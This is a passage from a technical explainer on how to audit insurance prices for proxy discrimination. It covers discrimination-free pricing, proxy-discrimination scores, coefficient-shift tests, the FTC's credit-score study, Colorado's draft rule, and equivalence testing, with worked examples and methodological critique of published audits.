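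The correction had other drawbacks in that simulation. At a moderate correlation between age and sex, the mean squared error was 100 for the price that used sex, 197 for the unaware price and 218 for the discrimination-free price. The discrimination-free price also brought in an average of 39.63 per customer, while claims averaged 41.25, so the insurer would have to raise premiums by about 4% to cover its claims. Choosing different weights w(a) can remove the shortfall.

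### What changes under a causal definition

When claims are split by group, the location-cost portfolio shows no proxy discrimination under the definition based on inference, but it may still be discriminatory under a causal definition. Suppose group 1 is concentrated in the city because suburban landlords refused to rent to its members. There is then a causal path from group to location to price. Someone who considers that path discriminatory would object to the $36 gap between the groups' average premiums, even though city driving costs more for everyone.

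Suppose instead that both groups live all over the region, but the insurer happens to advertise in city media that group 1 reads and suburban media that group 0 reads. Location and group would be just as strongly associated among its customers, but group membership would not be the reason anyone lives in the city. The insurer's data would look the same in both cases, so the auditor would need to know about the housing market and the insurer's advertising to tell them apart.

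Lindholm and colleagues avoid causal assumptions partly for this reason. Inferring someone's group from their rating variables requires only a statistical association, and many associations in insurance data arise from which customers an insurer happens to have attracted. With dozens of rating variables, nobody is likely to know the full causal structure. Road accidents also depend on things that insurers never observe, such as a driver's health and state of mind on the day. Under additional causal assumptions, the discrimination-free price measures the causal effect of the rating variables on claims, so the two approaches can agree.

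The drawback of avoiding causes is that the verdict depends on what the insurer records. In the group-cost portfolio, group 1 might cost $100 more only because its members drive more miles. As long as the insurer has no mileage data, charging by location counts as proxy discrimination. Once it records mileage, group membership no longer helps to predict claims, and the insurer can charge for the miles without any correction. Group 1 would then pay $100 more on average, up from $36. Whether that is fairer depends on why its members drive more, which is again a causal question.

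### A score for proxy discrimination

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, turned the definition based on inference into a score that an auditor can calculate for any set of prices, without access to the insurer's model. The auditor first estimates the group-specific costs m(x, a), then looks for the combination of them that comes closest to the actual prices:

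PD = min E[(P − c − Σₐ vₐ m(X, a))²] / Var(P)

The minimum is over a constant c and weights vₐ that are the same for every customer. The weights are nonnegative and sum to at most 1. The score is 0 if some choice of c and weights matches the prices exactly, and 1 if the group-specific costs explain none of the variation in prices. A price that is the same for everyone scores 0 by convention.

The table gives the score of the unaware price in four invented portfolios with the same group shares. In the *mixed* portfolio, city driving adds $30 to the expected cost and belonging to group 1 adds $50. In the *offsetting* portfolio, everyone pays $150.

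| Portfolio | Cost in group 0, suburbs and city | Cost in group 1, suburbs and city | Unaware price | Discrimination-free price | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-cost | $100 and $100 | $200 and $200 | $120 and $180 | $150 and $150 | 1 |
| Location-cost | $120 and $180 | $120 and $180 | $120 and $180 | $120 and $180 | 0 |
| Mixed | $110 and $140 | $160 and $190 | $120 and $180 | $135 and $165 | 0.25 |
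| Offsetting | $170 and $230 | $70 and $130 | $150 and $150 | $120 and $180 | 0 |

The score distinguishes the group-cost portfolio from the location-cost portfolio, which the conditional independence test could not do. Intermediate values are easy to misread because the score compares squared differences. In the mixed portfolio, proxying accounts for half of the price difference between city and suburbs ($30 of $60), but the score is only a quarter.

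Lindholm and colleagues applied the measure to about 165,500 policy-years of car insurance from a large multinational insurer, which recorded its customers' ethnicity but did not use it in pricing. One of the five ethnic groups had 36 claims per 100 policy-years, and the other four had between 23 and 26. The researchers used predicted claim frequency as the price. The unaware price scored 0.00277. The square root of that score is about 0.05, which means that prices typically differed from the nearest non-proxying price by about 5% of their standard deviation. The score was much higher for drivers aged around 20 in the group with the most claims.

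Removing the proxying did little to equalize prices between ethnic groups. Differences between the groups' averages made up 6.4% of the variance in the unaware price and 5.3% in the discrimination-free price. By this definition, most of the difference between groups' average prices in this portfolio was not due to proxy discrimination.

### Problems with the score

Prices can get a high score even if they are unrelated to protected groups. Suppose every driver has an expected cost of $150, and an insurer tosses a coin to decide whether to charge each driver $140 or $160. The group-specific costs explain none of this variation, so the score is 1, although the coin toss is unrelated to anyone's group. An auditor could not accurately call this proxy discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues reply in effect that price differences unrelated to cost are undesirable anyway, which may be true.

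Ordinary profit margins can also raise the score. If the insurer in the location-cost portfolio adds 25% to every premium, the prices become $150 and $225, a difference of $75. The weights cannot sum to more than 1, so the closest allowed combination has a difference of only $60, and the score rises from 0 to (15/75)² = 0.04. The 2026 paper lists among the measure's properties that multiplying all prices by a positive constant does not change the score. One of its own examples contradicts this, because a price of ½ + 2X scores 0.25 while 3X, the same price rescaled and shifted, scores 0.44. An auditor should therefore remove any percentage margin before calculating the score.

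In the offsetting portfolio, the unaware price proxy-discriminates under the 2024 definition, because it would change if group 1 were spread evenly, but it scores 0. The score also fails to detect partial cancellation. In an example from the 2026 paper, the rating variable and the group both raise costs but are negatively associated, so inferring the group flattens the price. The score is 0 however strong the negative association is.

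Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, propose an alternative that can detect such cancellation. They give the unaware price two inputs where it normally has one:

V(x, x′) = Σₐ m(x, a) × Pr(A = a | X = x′)

The first input determines the costs, and the second determines the group shares. When x and x′ are equal, V is the unaware price. Changing x′ from suburbs to city while x stays at suburbs shows how much of the price difference comes from inferring the group. This amount is $60 in the group-cost portfolio, $0 in the location-cost portfolio, $30 in the mixed portfolio and −$60 in the offsetting one.

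For continuous variables such as age, Abootalebi and colleagues use derivatives instead of these jumps. With two groups, the proxy effect is the rate at which one group's share changes with age, multiplied by the cost difference between the groups at that age. They found weak but systematic proxy effects related to gender in two insurance datasets. In one, the odds that a policyholder was a woman fell by only about 1% with each year of age, so age was a weak predictor of gender. This method is less useful to an auditor than the 2026 score, which works with any prices, because it analyses the unaware price, which may not be what the insurer charges.

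Both approaches average over everyone, which can hide large effects on a few people. *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates* (Côté, Côté and Charpentier, 2026) therefore calculates, for each policyholder, the difference between the unaware price, which leaves out the protected variable, and a price that controls for it. The paper analyses about 768,000 insured vehicles in Québec and treats a low credit score as the protected characteristic. If the insurer left credit scores out of its model, most policyholders would pay slightly less than the price that controls for credit scores, but a minority would pay 15% to 30% more.

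### Equal prices at equal risk as a goal in itself

A failed conditional independence test is rather weak evidence of proxy discrimination, but a regulator may want people of equal risk to pay equal prices whatever the cause of the difference. A driver who pays $30 more than someone of equal risk is $30 worse off whether or not the insurer's model inferred the driver's group. *Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Hardy, 2023) lists conditional demographic parity and the discrimination-free premium as separate criteria for a fair price.

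Some legal definitions also focus on outcomes. Abootalebi and colleagues cite the EU's 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women in access to goods and services, which defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral rule or practice that disproportionately disadvantages one sex. That definition does not depend on how the practice came about.

Looking at outcomes can reveal price differences unrelated to predicting claims. Suppose drivers in the suburbs and the city all have an expected cost of $150, but the insurer charges $30 more in the city because people there compare fewer quotes. With the same group shares as before, group 1 pays $18 more on average than group 0 at equal risk. The insurer never used the association between location and group, and would charge the same city surcharge if group 1 lived in the suburbs, so its rule avoids proxy discrimination under the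 2024 definition. A conditional independence audit would find the $18 gap without the insurer's pricing model or claims data split by group.

Côté and colleagues call the broader principle solidarity, one of three dimensions of fairness in insurance along with actuarial fairness and causality. Actuarial fairness means that people pay what they are expected to cost. Solidarity means that protected groups pay similar premiums even if their costs differ, which requires some customers to subsidise others on purpose. Conditional parity lies between the two, and R determines where. Prices can follow costs closely if R includes every predictor of cost, but if R includes only a short list of approved factors, the insurer has to spread the remaining cost differences across both groups.

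The main objection is that passing the test can require an insurer to ignore a real difference in risk or to set prices by group. Suppose a regulator required the insurer in the location-cost portfolio to close the $36 gap that appears when the auditor controls for drivers' own claims. The insurer could ignore location and charge everyone $150, although city drivers cost $60 more. Or it could keep charging by location, but give group 1 drivers an $18 discount and charge group 0 drivers $18 more. Two neighbours with identical records could then be charged prices that differ by $36 because of their group, which is direct discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that adjust prices to achieve demographic parity.

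Côté and colleagues suggest a compromise for insurers that want to equalize premiums across groups without setting them by group. The insurer first uses group membership to calculate prices that have similar distributions in every group. It then approximates those prices as closely as possible using only the permitted rating variables. Two neighbours with identical records then pay the same, but the groups' premiums may no longer match exactly.

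## How can an auditor find which rating variable is standing in for the group?

An insurer cannot learn what to change from a test of the whole price. If premiums depend on ZIP code, credit history and a dozen other variables, a regulator who suspects proxy discrimination will want to know which one is responsible. An auditor can check whether the suspected variable, W, predicts group membership, whether it still does so among people of equal risk, or whether its coefficient in a regression changes when the group indicator is added. This change is called the coefficient shift.

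### Does the variable predict the group?

Credit-based insurance scores, which insurers calculate from credit histories to predict claims, are closely related to race in the United States. Congress told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to find out whether they act as a proxy. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) reports that the median Black customer scored at the 23rd percentile of all scores, the median Hispanic customer at the 32nd and the median white customer at the 54th. Controlling for age, gender and neighbourhood income raised the Black and Hispanic figures only to the 27th and 37th.

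But a variable can predict group membership without being a proxy. In both of the previous section's portfolios, group 1 makes up 20% of suburban drivers and 80% of city drivers, but location is a proxy only in the group-cost portfolio. In the location-cost portfolio, city driving itself costs $60 more. Huang and Hooker likewise point out that training a classifier to predict A from all the rating variables shows only that they could act as a proxy.

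Checking whether a rating variable W predicts group membership A among people with equal risk is more useful for explaining a gap found by a conditional independence audit. Suppose some drivers all have the same expected cost, but the insurer charges $60 more in the city and $20 more for poor credit. In group 1, 80% live in the city and 60% have poor credit, compared with 20% and 40% in group 0. The 60-point difference in location adds $60 × 0.6 = $36 to the gap in average prices, and the 20-point difference in credit adds $20 × 0.2 = $4. An auditor who has the tariff can do this calculation for every variable. If a variable is equally common in both groups at equal risk, a surcharge on it adds nothing to the gap in average prices.

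This still doesn't distinguish the two portfolios. Among drivers with the same R, location predicts group in both portfolios if R is each driver's own claims, and in neither if R is true expected cost.

### Where the coefficient shift comes from

The coefficient shift also takes into account whether group membership matters for the outcome. Let Y be the outcome, either price or claims cost. The auditor fits it twice:

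Y = a + φW + γR + error
Y = a′ + φ′W + κA + γ′R + error

The shift is φ − φ′. To see what determines it, regress group membership on the same controls:

A = c + λW + θR + error

Substituting this expression for A into the second equation gives W a total coefficient of φ′ + κλ. The leftover errors are uncorrelated with W and R, so this must be the first regression, and

φ − φ′ = κλ

With least squares on the same data, the shift exactly equals the coefficient on the group multiplied by the coefficient on W in a regression that predicts the group from W and R. The shift is zero if the group makes no difference to the outcome once W and R are known, or if W does not help to predict the group once R is known.

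In the group-cost portfolio, regressing claims cost on location gives a slope of $60. Adding the group to the regression gives κ = $100, and λ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The slope on location therefore falls by κλ = $60, to zero. In the location-cost portfolio, κ is zero, so the slope stays at $60.

| Test of location | Group-cost portfolio | Location-cost portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's share, suburbs and city | 20% and 80% | 20% and 80% |
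| The same among drivers with equal claims of their own | About 20% and 80% | 20% and 80% |
| Slope in a claims-cost regression, without and with A | $60 and $0 | $60 and $60 |
| Slope in a price regression, without and with A | $60 and $60 | $60 and $60 |

A regression of price cannot identify the proxy here. Location determines the price in both portfolios, so the group indicator explains no further variation. The slope is $60 in both, and the auditor would wrongly clear the pure proxy.

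An auditor with claims data can combine the two regressions by comparing what the insurer charges for W with φ′ from the claims-cost regression. In the group-cost portfolio, the insurer charges $60 more for a city address, although it adds nothing to the cost of insuring members of either group. In the location-cost portfolio, the extra charge for a city address matches the cost it adds.

Errors in the group indicator make a proxy look more legitimate than it is. If 10% of the group labels in the group-cost portfolio are wrong at random, the slope falls only to $28, and city driving appears to have a cost of its own. The method also assumes that W has the same effect in every group. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models* (1997), written for US education statisticians, recommends testing this assumption first and advises against drawing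 conclusions from the shift if the effects differ substantially.

### The FTC's test of credit scores

The FTC applied this method to claims costs. It obtained race and ethnicity from Social Security records and first checked whether scores predicted claims within each group. They generally did, so scores could not be acting solely as a proxy.

It then estimated how claims costs differed by race, controlling for other risk factors but not for scores. Insurers paid out 48% more on Black customers than on white customers for bodily injury cover, 43% more for collision and 63% more for comprehensive cover, which includes theft. For property damage liability, only Asian customers had significantly higher costs than white customers.

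The product κλ explains what happened when the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to the models. For property damage, scores had no proxy effect. Black and white customers cost about the same, so κ was small for that comparison. Asian customers cost more, but their scores were close to the overall average, so λ was small. Scores had a proxy effect for the other types of cover. Without the controls, customers in the lowest tenth of scores cost 2.20 times as much as those in the highest tenth for bodily injury, 2.03 times for collision and 1.95 times for comprehensive. With the controls, the ratios fell to 2.10, 1.93 and 1.74.

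The FTC also calculated how much each variable raised a group's average predicted cost, using coefficients estimated without and then with the controls.

| Variable added to the model | Increase for Black customers, without and with controls | Increase for Hispanic customers, without and with controls |
|---|---|---|
| Credit-based score | 10.0% and 8.9% | 4.2% and 3.5% |
| Geographic risk | 5.4% and 4.7% | 3.3% and 2.2% |
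| Years with the insurer | 0.4% and 0.1% | 2.4% and 1.9% |
| Prior claims | 2.4% and 2.2% | 0.3% and 0.2% |

The proxy effect of credit scores was 1.1 percentage points for Black customers (11% of the total increase) and 0.7 for Hispanic customers (17%). The proportion was at least as high for geographic risk, so it is hard to single out credit scores as a proxy, although their total effect on Black customers was the largest in the table.

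These estimates could be too high or too low. The FTC warned that its geographic measure came from property damage claims and was a poor guide to theft. The race variable may therefore have reflected differences in theft between neighbourhoods, which would exaggerate the proxy effect for comprehensive cover. Errors in the race data would make the proxy effect look smaller than it is.

The FTC also tried and failed to build a score that predicted claims equally well but differed less between groups. When it controlled for race, ethnicity and income while choosing the credit variables, 13 of the 15 variables were the same as in a model built without those controls.

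### What the two sides made of it

Insurers welcomed the FTC report. PropertyCasualty360's *FTC Sees Credit Scoring as Valid Tool* (2007) quotes David Snyder of the American Insurance Association, who said the report confirmed that scores help match prices to individual risk. By contrast, in *Credit-based insurance premiums hurt minorities* (2007), Consumer Reports took the study as confirmation that Black and Hispanic drivers pay more because insurers use scores. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center accused the FTC of playing down its own findings on race.

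Both sides could cite the same table. Consumer groups objected to the whole 10% increase for Black customers, while the FTC's conclusion that scores have little effect as a proxy rests on the 1.1 points that disappear when race is controlled for. The other 8.9% arises because low scores predict higher claims even among customers of the same race, and Black customers have lower scores on average. The FTC could not say *why* scores predict claims. Calling the 8.9% fair or unfair depends on whether equal treatment means ignoring race or avoiding unequal effects, which a coefficient shift cannot settle. (The FTC also measured predicted claims costs, not the premiums that customers paid.)

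According to insideARM, Pamela Jones Harbour, one of the five commissioners, dissented because she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set", which came from five insurers with 27% of the market. If she was right, every figure in the table is in doubt, including those that consumer groups cited.

### Keeping the variable without its proxy effect

A regulator who finds a proxy effect can remove it without banning the variable. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a method that predicts more accurately than a model that omits the variable. The company fits its model with the group indicator A included, so that W's estimated effect excludes differences between groups. It then sets A to its average value for everyone when it calculates predictions.

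In the previous section's mixed portfolio, city driving adds $30 to the expected cost and belonging to group 1 adds $50. Under a model that omits the group, city drivers pay $60 more than other drivers. Under Pope and Sydnor's method they pay $30 more, $165 instead of $135. These are also the discrimination-free prices, because the model is linear and the effect of location is the same in both groups.

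| Pricing method in the mixed portfolio | Suburbs and city | Typical error in predicting expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the group, keep location | $120 and $180 | $20 |
| Pope and Sydnor's method | $135 and $165 | $25 |
| Ban location as well | $150 and $150 | $36 |

The FTC had used a similar technique to calculate its 8.9%. It took the effects of credit scores from the model that included race, made predictions without the race coefficients, and scaled those predictions so that total predicted claims matched actual claims.

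Prince and Schwarcz suggest models of this kind as one remedy for proxy discrimination. They also suggest requiring companies to collect and disclose data on protected groups, which would support the first remedy because fitting such a model requires group data.

### Colorado's draft test can flag the wrong variable

Colorado's 2023 draft rule for life insurers, as Huang and Hooker describe it, applies the coefficient shift to the insurer's decisions instead of to claims. The insurer regresses the premium rate per $1,000 of cover on traditional underwriting factors and non-traditional variables, once with race included and once without. If a non-traditional variable's coefficient shifts between the two regressions, the shift counts as evidence that the variable may contribute to unfair discrimination.

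If a price regression contains every variable the insurer uses, in the right form, nothing will shift, as in the two portfolios. A shift appears only when the regression omits or misrepresents something that affects the price and is related to group membership. An auditor using the draft test would then attribute the effect of a missing variable to one in the regression.

The insurer in this example charges $60 more in the city and $20 more for poor credit, and location and credit are unrelated within each group. If the auditor's regression includes credit but not location, adding group membership lowers the coefficient on credit from $27.20 to $20, or 26%. If it includes location but not credit, adding group membership lowers the coefficient on location from $62.40 to $60, or 4%. If it includes both, neither coefficient changes. Credit therefore shows the larger shift when each variable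 is included alone, even though location accounts for $36 of the $40 price gap between the groups.

The draft recommends logistic regression for decisions to approve or reject an applicant, but logistic coefficients can also shift when the auditor adds the group, even if W is unrelated to it. Suppose W indicates a high credit score, which half of each group has, and a high score quadruples the odds of approval in both groups. The approval rate then rises from 80% to 94% in group 0 and from 20% to 50% in group 1. If the groups are the same size, the overall rate rises from 50% to 72%, which multiplies the odds by only 2.6. The coefficient on the score is the logarithm of the odds ratio, so it goes from 0.95 to 1.39 when the auditor adds the group. The formula κλ would give a shift of zero, but it holds for linear regression, not logistic regression.

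### Thirty-four insurers in Illinois

Huang and Hooker ran a price version of the test on ProPublica's Illinois quotes. They regressed the logarithm of each insurer's premium on the logarithm of the state's average claims cost and a Chicago indicator, then added an indicator for majority-minority ZIP codes. Claims cost was the suspected variable, so they flagged an insurer if adding the ZIP code indicator shifted the claims cost coefficient by a statistically significant amount that exceeded 10% of its original value. They describe the 10% threshold as their own judgment.

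None of the 34 shifts in the coefficient was significant when the standard error was computed as if the two estimates were independent. With the corrected standard error, all 34 were significant, and 16 also exceeded 10%. The largest shift was 22.2%, at Farmers Automobile.

The claims cost is also the risk measure in the test for price gaps, so the two tests are nearly the same. In the formula κλ, κ is an insurer's price gap at equal risk, and λ describes how claims costs and minority status are related across Illinois ZIP codes. λ is the same for every insurer because the ZIP codes are the same. For all 34 insurers, the shift divided by the price gap is between 0.091 and 0.094. Finding a shift for every insurer therefore adds almost nothing to the finding that they all have a price gap.

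The 10% rule does change the result, but insurers whose prices respond weakly to the state's claims figures fail it more easily, because it divides the shift by the coefficient on risk. USAA Casualty fails with a shift of 11.5%, although its price gap is only $35 a year. State Farm Mutual passes with a shift of 7.4%, although its gap is $92. When claims costs are 10% higher, State Farm's premiums are about 2.7% higher and USAA Casualty's only 0.7%.

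The coefficient can also shift when an insurer prices accurately but the risk measure is noisy. In the earlier example of noisy claims records, the groups' true costs average $400 and $450, and half the variation in recorded cost within each group is noise. If an insurer charges exactly the true cost, the coefficient on recorded cost is 0.56 when the regression leaves out the group and 0.50 when it includes it. The shift is 10% of the original coefficient, right at the threshold.

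It is also unclear what an insurer that failed the test should change, since it might not use the state's claims figures to set prices. Huang and Hooker chose the variable because the public data contain no other candidate. Huang stresses in UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* that the example illustrates the method and does not support conclusions about individual insurers.

### How precise is a coefficient shift?

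Huang and Hooker's main contribution on this point is a new standard error. The two regressions use the same premiums, so their estimates of the coefficient on W rise and fall together, and most of the sampling error cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other:

Var(φ̂ − φ̂′) = Var(φ̂) + Var(φ̂′) − 2 Cov(φ̂, φ̂′)

Leaving out the last term makes the shift look far less certain than it is. Including it reduced the standard errors by 92% on average, as expected if the two estimates were equally precise and had a correlation of 0.993. For Metropolitan Property and Casualty, the ratio of the shift to its standard error rose from 1.34 to 15.73.

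They are right that the covariance belongs in the formula. But they call leaving it out "standard practice" without naming an audit that did so, and they trace the practice to a specification test that Jerry Hausman published in 1978. Hausman's test compares an efficient estimate with a less efficient one. Under the null hypothesis, the efficient estimate is uncorrelated with the *difference* between them, so the variance of the difference is the larger variance minus the smaller one. The test does not assume that the two estimates are themselves uncorrelated, which would make the variance of the difference the sum of the two variances.

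Nor is the covariance peculiar to pricing algorithms that always return the same quote, as Huang and Hooker suggest. It arises whenever two regressions use the same data. Clogg, Petkova and Haritou published standard errors for comparing coefficients between models in 1995, treating the predictors as fixed. In a comment on their article the same year, Paul Allison allowed for predictors that vary from sample to sample. In the notation used here, his formula for the simplest case is

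Var(shift) ≈ λ² Var(κ̂) + κ² Var(λ̂)

The National Institute of Statistical Sciences recommended this approach in 1997 and applied it to a comparison of discipline in Catholic and public schools. Controlling for students' socioeconomic status changed the difference between the school types by 0.077. Allison's formula gives a standard error of 0.044, whereas treating the estimates as independent would give 0.160. In *Clogg, Petkova, and Haritou (1995)*, a post to a mailing list for users of the statistics package Stata, Jacobs (2006) pointed readers to a built-in command for comparing coefficients across models. The FTC used bootstrapping to calculate confidence intervals for its own shifts. Bootstrapping accounts for the covariance if both models are fitted to each resample of customers.

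Huang and Hooker's standard error for the shift wrongly depends on the units in which premiums are measured. For the price gap, they use the standard robust formula, which depends on each residual, the part of the price that the regression does not explain, but for the shift they replace the residual with the price itself. Measuring premiums in cents instead of dollars adds 4.6 to the logarithm of every premium and leaves every slope unchanged, but it would make their standard error roughly 80% larger.

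The published figures suggest this matters. The standard errors of the price gaps range from 0.009 to 0.040 across the 34 insurers, while those of the shifts range only from 0.0018 to 0.0023. If the shift is λ times the price gap, its standard error should vary more across insurers than it does.

The product formula also limits how many standard errors from zero any of these shifts can be. Average claims cost is $179 in the 104 minority ZIP codes and $161 in the 819 others, with a standard deviation of $51, so the difference is about 3.4 standard errors from zero. A shift that depends on this relationship cannot be 15.73 standard errors from zero. Putting 3.4 into Allison's formula gives a ratio slightly above 3 for all 34 insurers. This is only a rough check, because the actual regressions use logarithms and control for Chicago.

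The shifts are still significant at that level, but they all depend on the same estimate of λ, so they are not 34 separate findings. The calculation also treats ZIP codes as independent. If correlation between neighbouring ZIP codes reduced the information in the sample as much as in the earlier example of rating territories, the ratio would fall to about 1, and none of the shifts would be significant.

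### Proxies made of several variables

Testing variables one at a time can miss a proxy formed by a combination of them. Suppose one rating variable equals the group indicator plus a large random number, and another records the same random number. The first is only weakly correlated with group membership and the second is uncorrelated with it, but subtracting the second from the first gives the group indicator exactly. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore look for proxies among the components of a model, which can combine several inputs. To count as a proxy, a component must be closely correlated with the protected attribute and influence the model's output.

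Overlapping variables cause a different problem. If an insurer uses both ZIP code and distance from the city centre, the two may carry almost the same information about group membership. Removing either one would then change little, because the refitted model would shift its weight to the other. The auditor can avoid this by testing related variables together, for example by adding up all the insurer's charges for location and comparing the total with what location adds to claims costs within each group.

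## How large a difference should fail an audit, and what do regulators require?

Few regulators would want to punish an insurer for a price gap of a few cents, so an audit needs a rule for how large a gap counts as a failure. A p-value cannot provide that rule because it depends on the sample size as well as the gap.

Suppose premiums average $400 and vary with a standard deviation of $150 among drivers of the same group and risk. An insurer with 100,000 customers, half from each group, can estimate the difference in premiums between groups at equal risk with a standard error of about $1. If the estimate is $3, a test at the 5% level rejects conditional independence, although $3 is less than 1% of the average premium. With 200 customers, the standard error is about $21. If this smaller insurer charged one group $30 more at equal risk, the same test would detect the difference only 29% of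 the time.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) raised this problem in a letter to Colorado's insurance commissioner, whose draft test relied on p-values. Passing every insurer whose gap is not statistically significant also gives insurers a reason to audit as few customers as possible.

### Three verdicts instead of two

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption. The regulator sets a tolerance δ, the size at which a gap becomes unacceptable, and the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least that large:

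H₀: |gap| ≥ δ  against  H₁: |gap| < δ

The price passes only if the test rejects H₀. Donald Schuirmann described the procedure in 1987 for drug regulation, where a manufacturer must show that two versions of a drug behave alike. Huang and Hooker propose it for pricing audits.

The auditor runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to show that the gap is below δ and one to show that it is above −δ. This is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, lies entirely between −δ and δ. The price passes if it does and fails if the whole interval lies outside that range. If the interval includes one of the limits, the verdict is "insufficient information", and the auditor has to collect more data.

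The table applies three rules to four invented insurers with an average premium of $400 and a tolerance of $20. Under Colorado's 2023 draft, a gap leads to further testing if it is statistically significant and at least 5% of the average price.

| Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significance test | Colorado's draft | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $1 | $1 to $5 | Fail | No further testing | Pass |
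| $30 | $21 | −$5 to $65 | Pass | No further testing | Insufficient information |
| $22 | $3 | $17 to $27 | Fail | Further testing | Insufficient information |
| $30 | $3 | $25 to $35 | Fail | Further testing | Fail |

Colorado's 5% threshold keeps large insurers from failing over trivial gaps, but a small insurer with a $30 gap passes. Huang and Hooker's criticism that the rule is sensitive to sample size therefore holds only for small insurers.

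Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the insurer, which controls the prices and most of the data. But a small insurer with fair prices may never have enough customers to pass. If the true gap is exactly $20, the insurer passes 5% of the time, fails 5% of the time and gets no verdict the other 90%, however much data it has.

Huang and Hooker give a formula for planning the sample:

n ≥ n₀ σ² (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² / (Δ − δ)²

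Here n₀ is the size of a pilot sample, σ is the standard error of the gap in that sample, Δ is the gap the auditor expects, and 1 − β is the desired chance of passing. With α at 5% and a desired chance of 80%, the two z values are 1.645 and 0.842. For the insurer with a $150 standard deviation and no true gap, the formula gives about 1,390 customers. This is too few, because the formula accounts for only one of the two limits, and with no true gap the estimate can fall beyond either. The chance of passing with 1,390 customers is 60%, and an 80% chance requires about 1,930. If the true gap is $10, the insurer needs about 5,600.

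The auditor has to fix the tolerance, controls and method before seeing any prices. Huang and Hooker also recommend collecting all quotes within a short period, in case the insurer updates its model halfway through. Under their protocol, an auditor who finds a failure searches for the variables responsible and repeats the test within risk tiers and regions. The insurer might then remove or recalibrate a variable, or retrain its model under a fairness constraint.

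### Standard errors for prices that aren't random

The audit's verdict depends on the width of the confidence interval, which the textbook standard error can make too wide or too narrow. The textbook formula assumes that the residuals in a regression of price on risk and group are equally spread out at every level of risk and in both groups. An insurer's algorithm always returns the same quote for the same driver, so these residuals are the parts of the tariff that the regression leaves out, such as territory factors, rather than random noise.

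Huang and Hooker use a robust formula, often called the sandwich estimator, that drops this assumption:

Var(β̂) = (Z′Z)⁻¹ (Σ zᵢzᵢ′eᵢ²) (Z′Z)⁻¹

Here zᵢ lists the regression's variables for observation i, Z stacks those lists into a table, and eᵢ is the residual. Their version, HC3, also enlarges the residuals of observations that pull the regression line towards them.

With only two groups and no other variables, the robust variance of the difference in mean price is roughly s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁, where s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of price in each group and n₀ and n₁ are the group sizes. The textbook formula uses one pooled standard deviation for both groups. If prices had a standard deviation of $80 across the 104 majority-minority ZIP codes in Huang and Hooker's Illinois data and $40 across the 819 others, the textbook standard error would be about $4.80 and the robust one about $8.00.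 If the standard deviation in the majority-minority ZIP codes were only $20, the textbook standard error would be about $4.00 and the robust one about $2.40.

The ratio of robust to textbook standard errors averaged 1.065 across the 34 Illinois insurers and ranged from 0.685 at Trumbull to 1.775 at Economy Preferred. The two standard errors differed by more than 15% for 14 insurers.

Huang and Hooker's own result shows that the textbook formula for standard errors works whenever the squared residuals are unrelated to the regression's variables. Algorithmic prices can meet this condition, because a fixed surcharge for something the auditor cannot see can look exactly like random noise. Calling the formula "structurally invalid" for algorithmic prices, as Huang and Hooker do, therefore goes too far. The robust formula, which Halbert White published in 1980, is the standard correction for unequal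 spread, and an auditor should use it whether or not prices are random.

### What does a nearly complete sample stand for?

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary between samples from a larger population. Huang and Hooker assume that the observations are random draws from such a population. This assumption suits an insurer that audits 5,000 of its 500,000 policies, but it is harder to apply to a state's ZIP codes. ProPublica collected quotes for 1,413 ZIP codes in Illinois, and Huang and Hooker's data cover 923. If those 923 were a random sample of the 1,413 and the auditor only wanted to know the gap across all 1,413, the usual standard error would be about 70% too large. If the auditor had quotes from every ZIP code, there would be no sampling error.

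An auditor can still justify the full standard error by treating the state's ZIP codes as one outcome of a process that could have produced others. The interval then shows whether the gap reflects a general pattern or depends on a few unusual places. This helps predict what the same tariff would do as neighbourhoods change, but an auditor doesn't need it to establish what the insurer charged in 2017.

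The choice of population can also change the estimate itself. Suppose 50 minority ZIP codes have 20,000 drivers each, who pay $10 more than drivers in comparable areas, and another 54 have 1,000 drivers each, who pay $100 more. The average gap is $57 per ZIP code but only $15 per driver. Huang and Hooker count every ZIP code equally, so their results describe the average ZIP code. A regulator concerned with the average customer would weight each ZIP code by the number of drivers the company insures there.

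### Thirty-four insurers and two tolerances

Huang and Hooker measured each insurer's price gap with the regression from the previous section, which controls for the state's average claims cost and for Chicago. They passed an insurer only if the dollar gap was below 5% of the mean premium ($18.51) and the ratio of the groups' prices was between 0.80 and 1.25.

The largest gap was at Metropolitan Property and Casualty. Its coefficient on the minority indicator is 0.356, and because the regression uses logarithms, the price ratio is e^0.356, or 1.427. Premiums in minority ZIP codes were therefore about 43% higher at the same recorded risk. On the mean premium of $370, that is 0.427 × $370 = $158 a year. With a robust standard error of 0.032, the 90% interval for the coefficient runs from 0.303 to 0.409, or from about $131 to $187. (The intervals that Huang and Hooker publish as 90% are narrower,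 at 1.28 standard errors on each side, which makes them 80% intervals.)

All 34 insurers fail, with gaps from $34 at Garrison to $158 at Metropolitan, whether the audit uses the correct intervals or textbook standard errors. If allowing for prices shared within rating territories widened the intervals by a factor of about 3.2, as in the earlier example, 31 insurers would still fail. The other three, all USAA companies, would move to "insufficient information".

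The tolerance makes a much bigger difference. Under the ratio limit alone, 17 insurers would pass, 8 would get no verdict and 9 would fail. Half of the insurers fail only because of the dollar limit. Huang and Hooker write that no interval comes near the upper ratio limit, but at least one in their table does.

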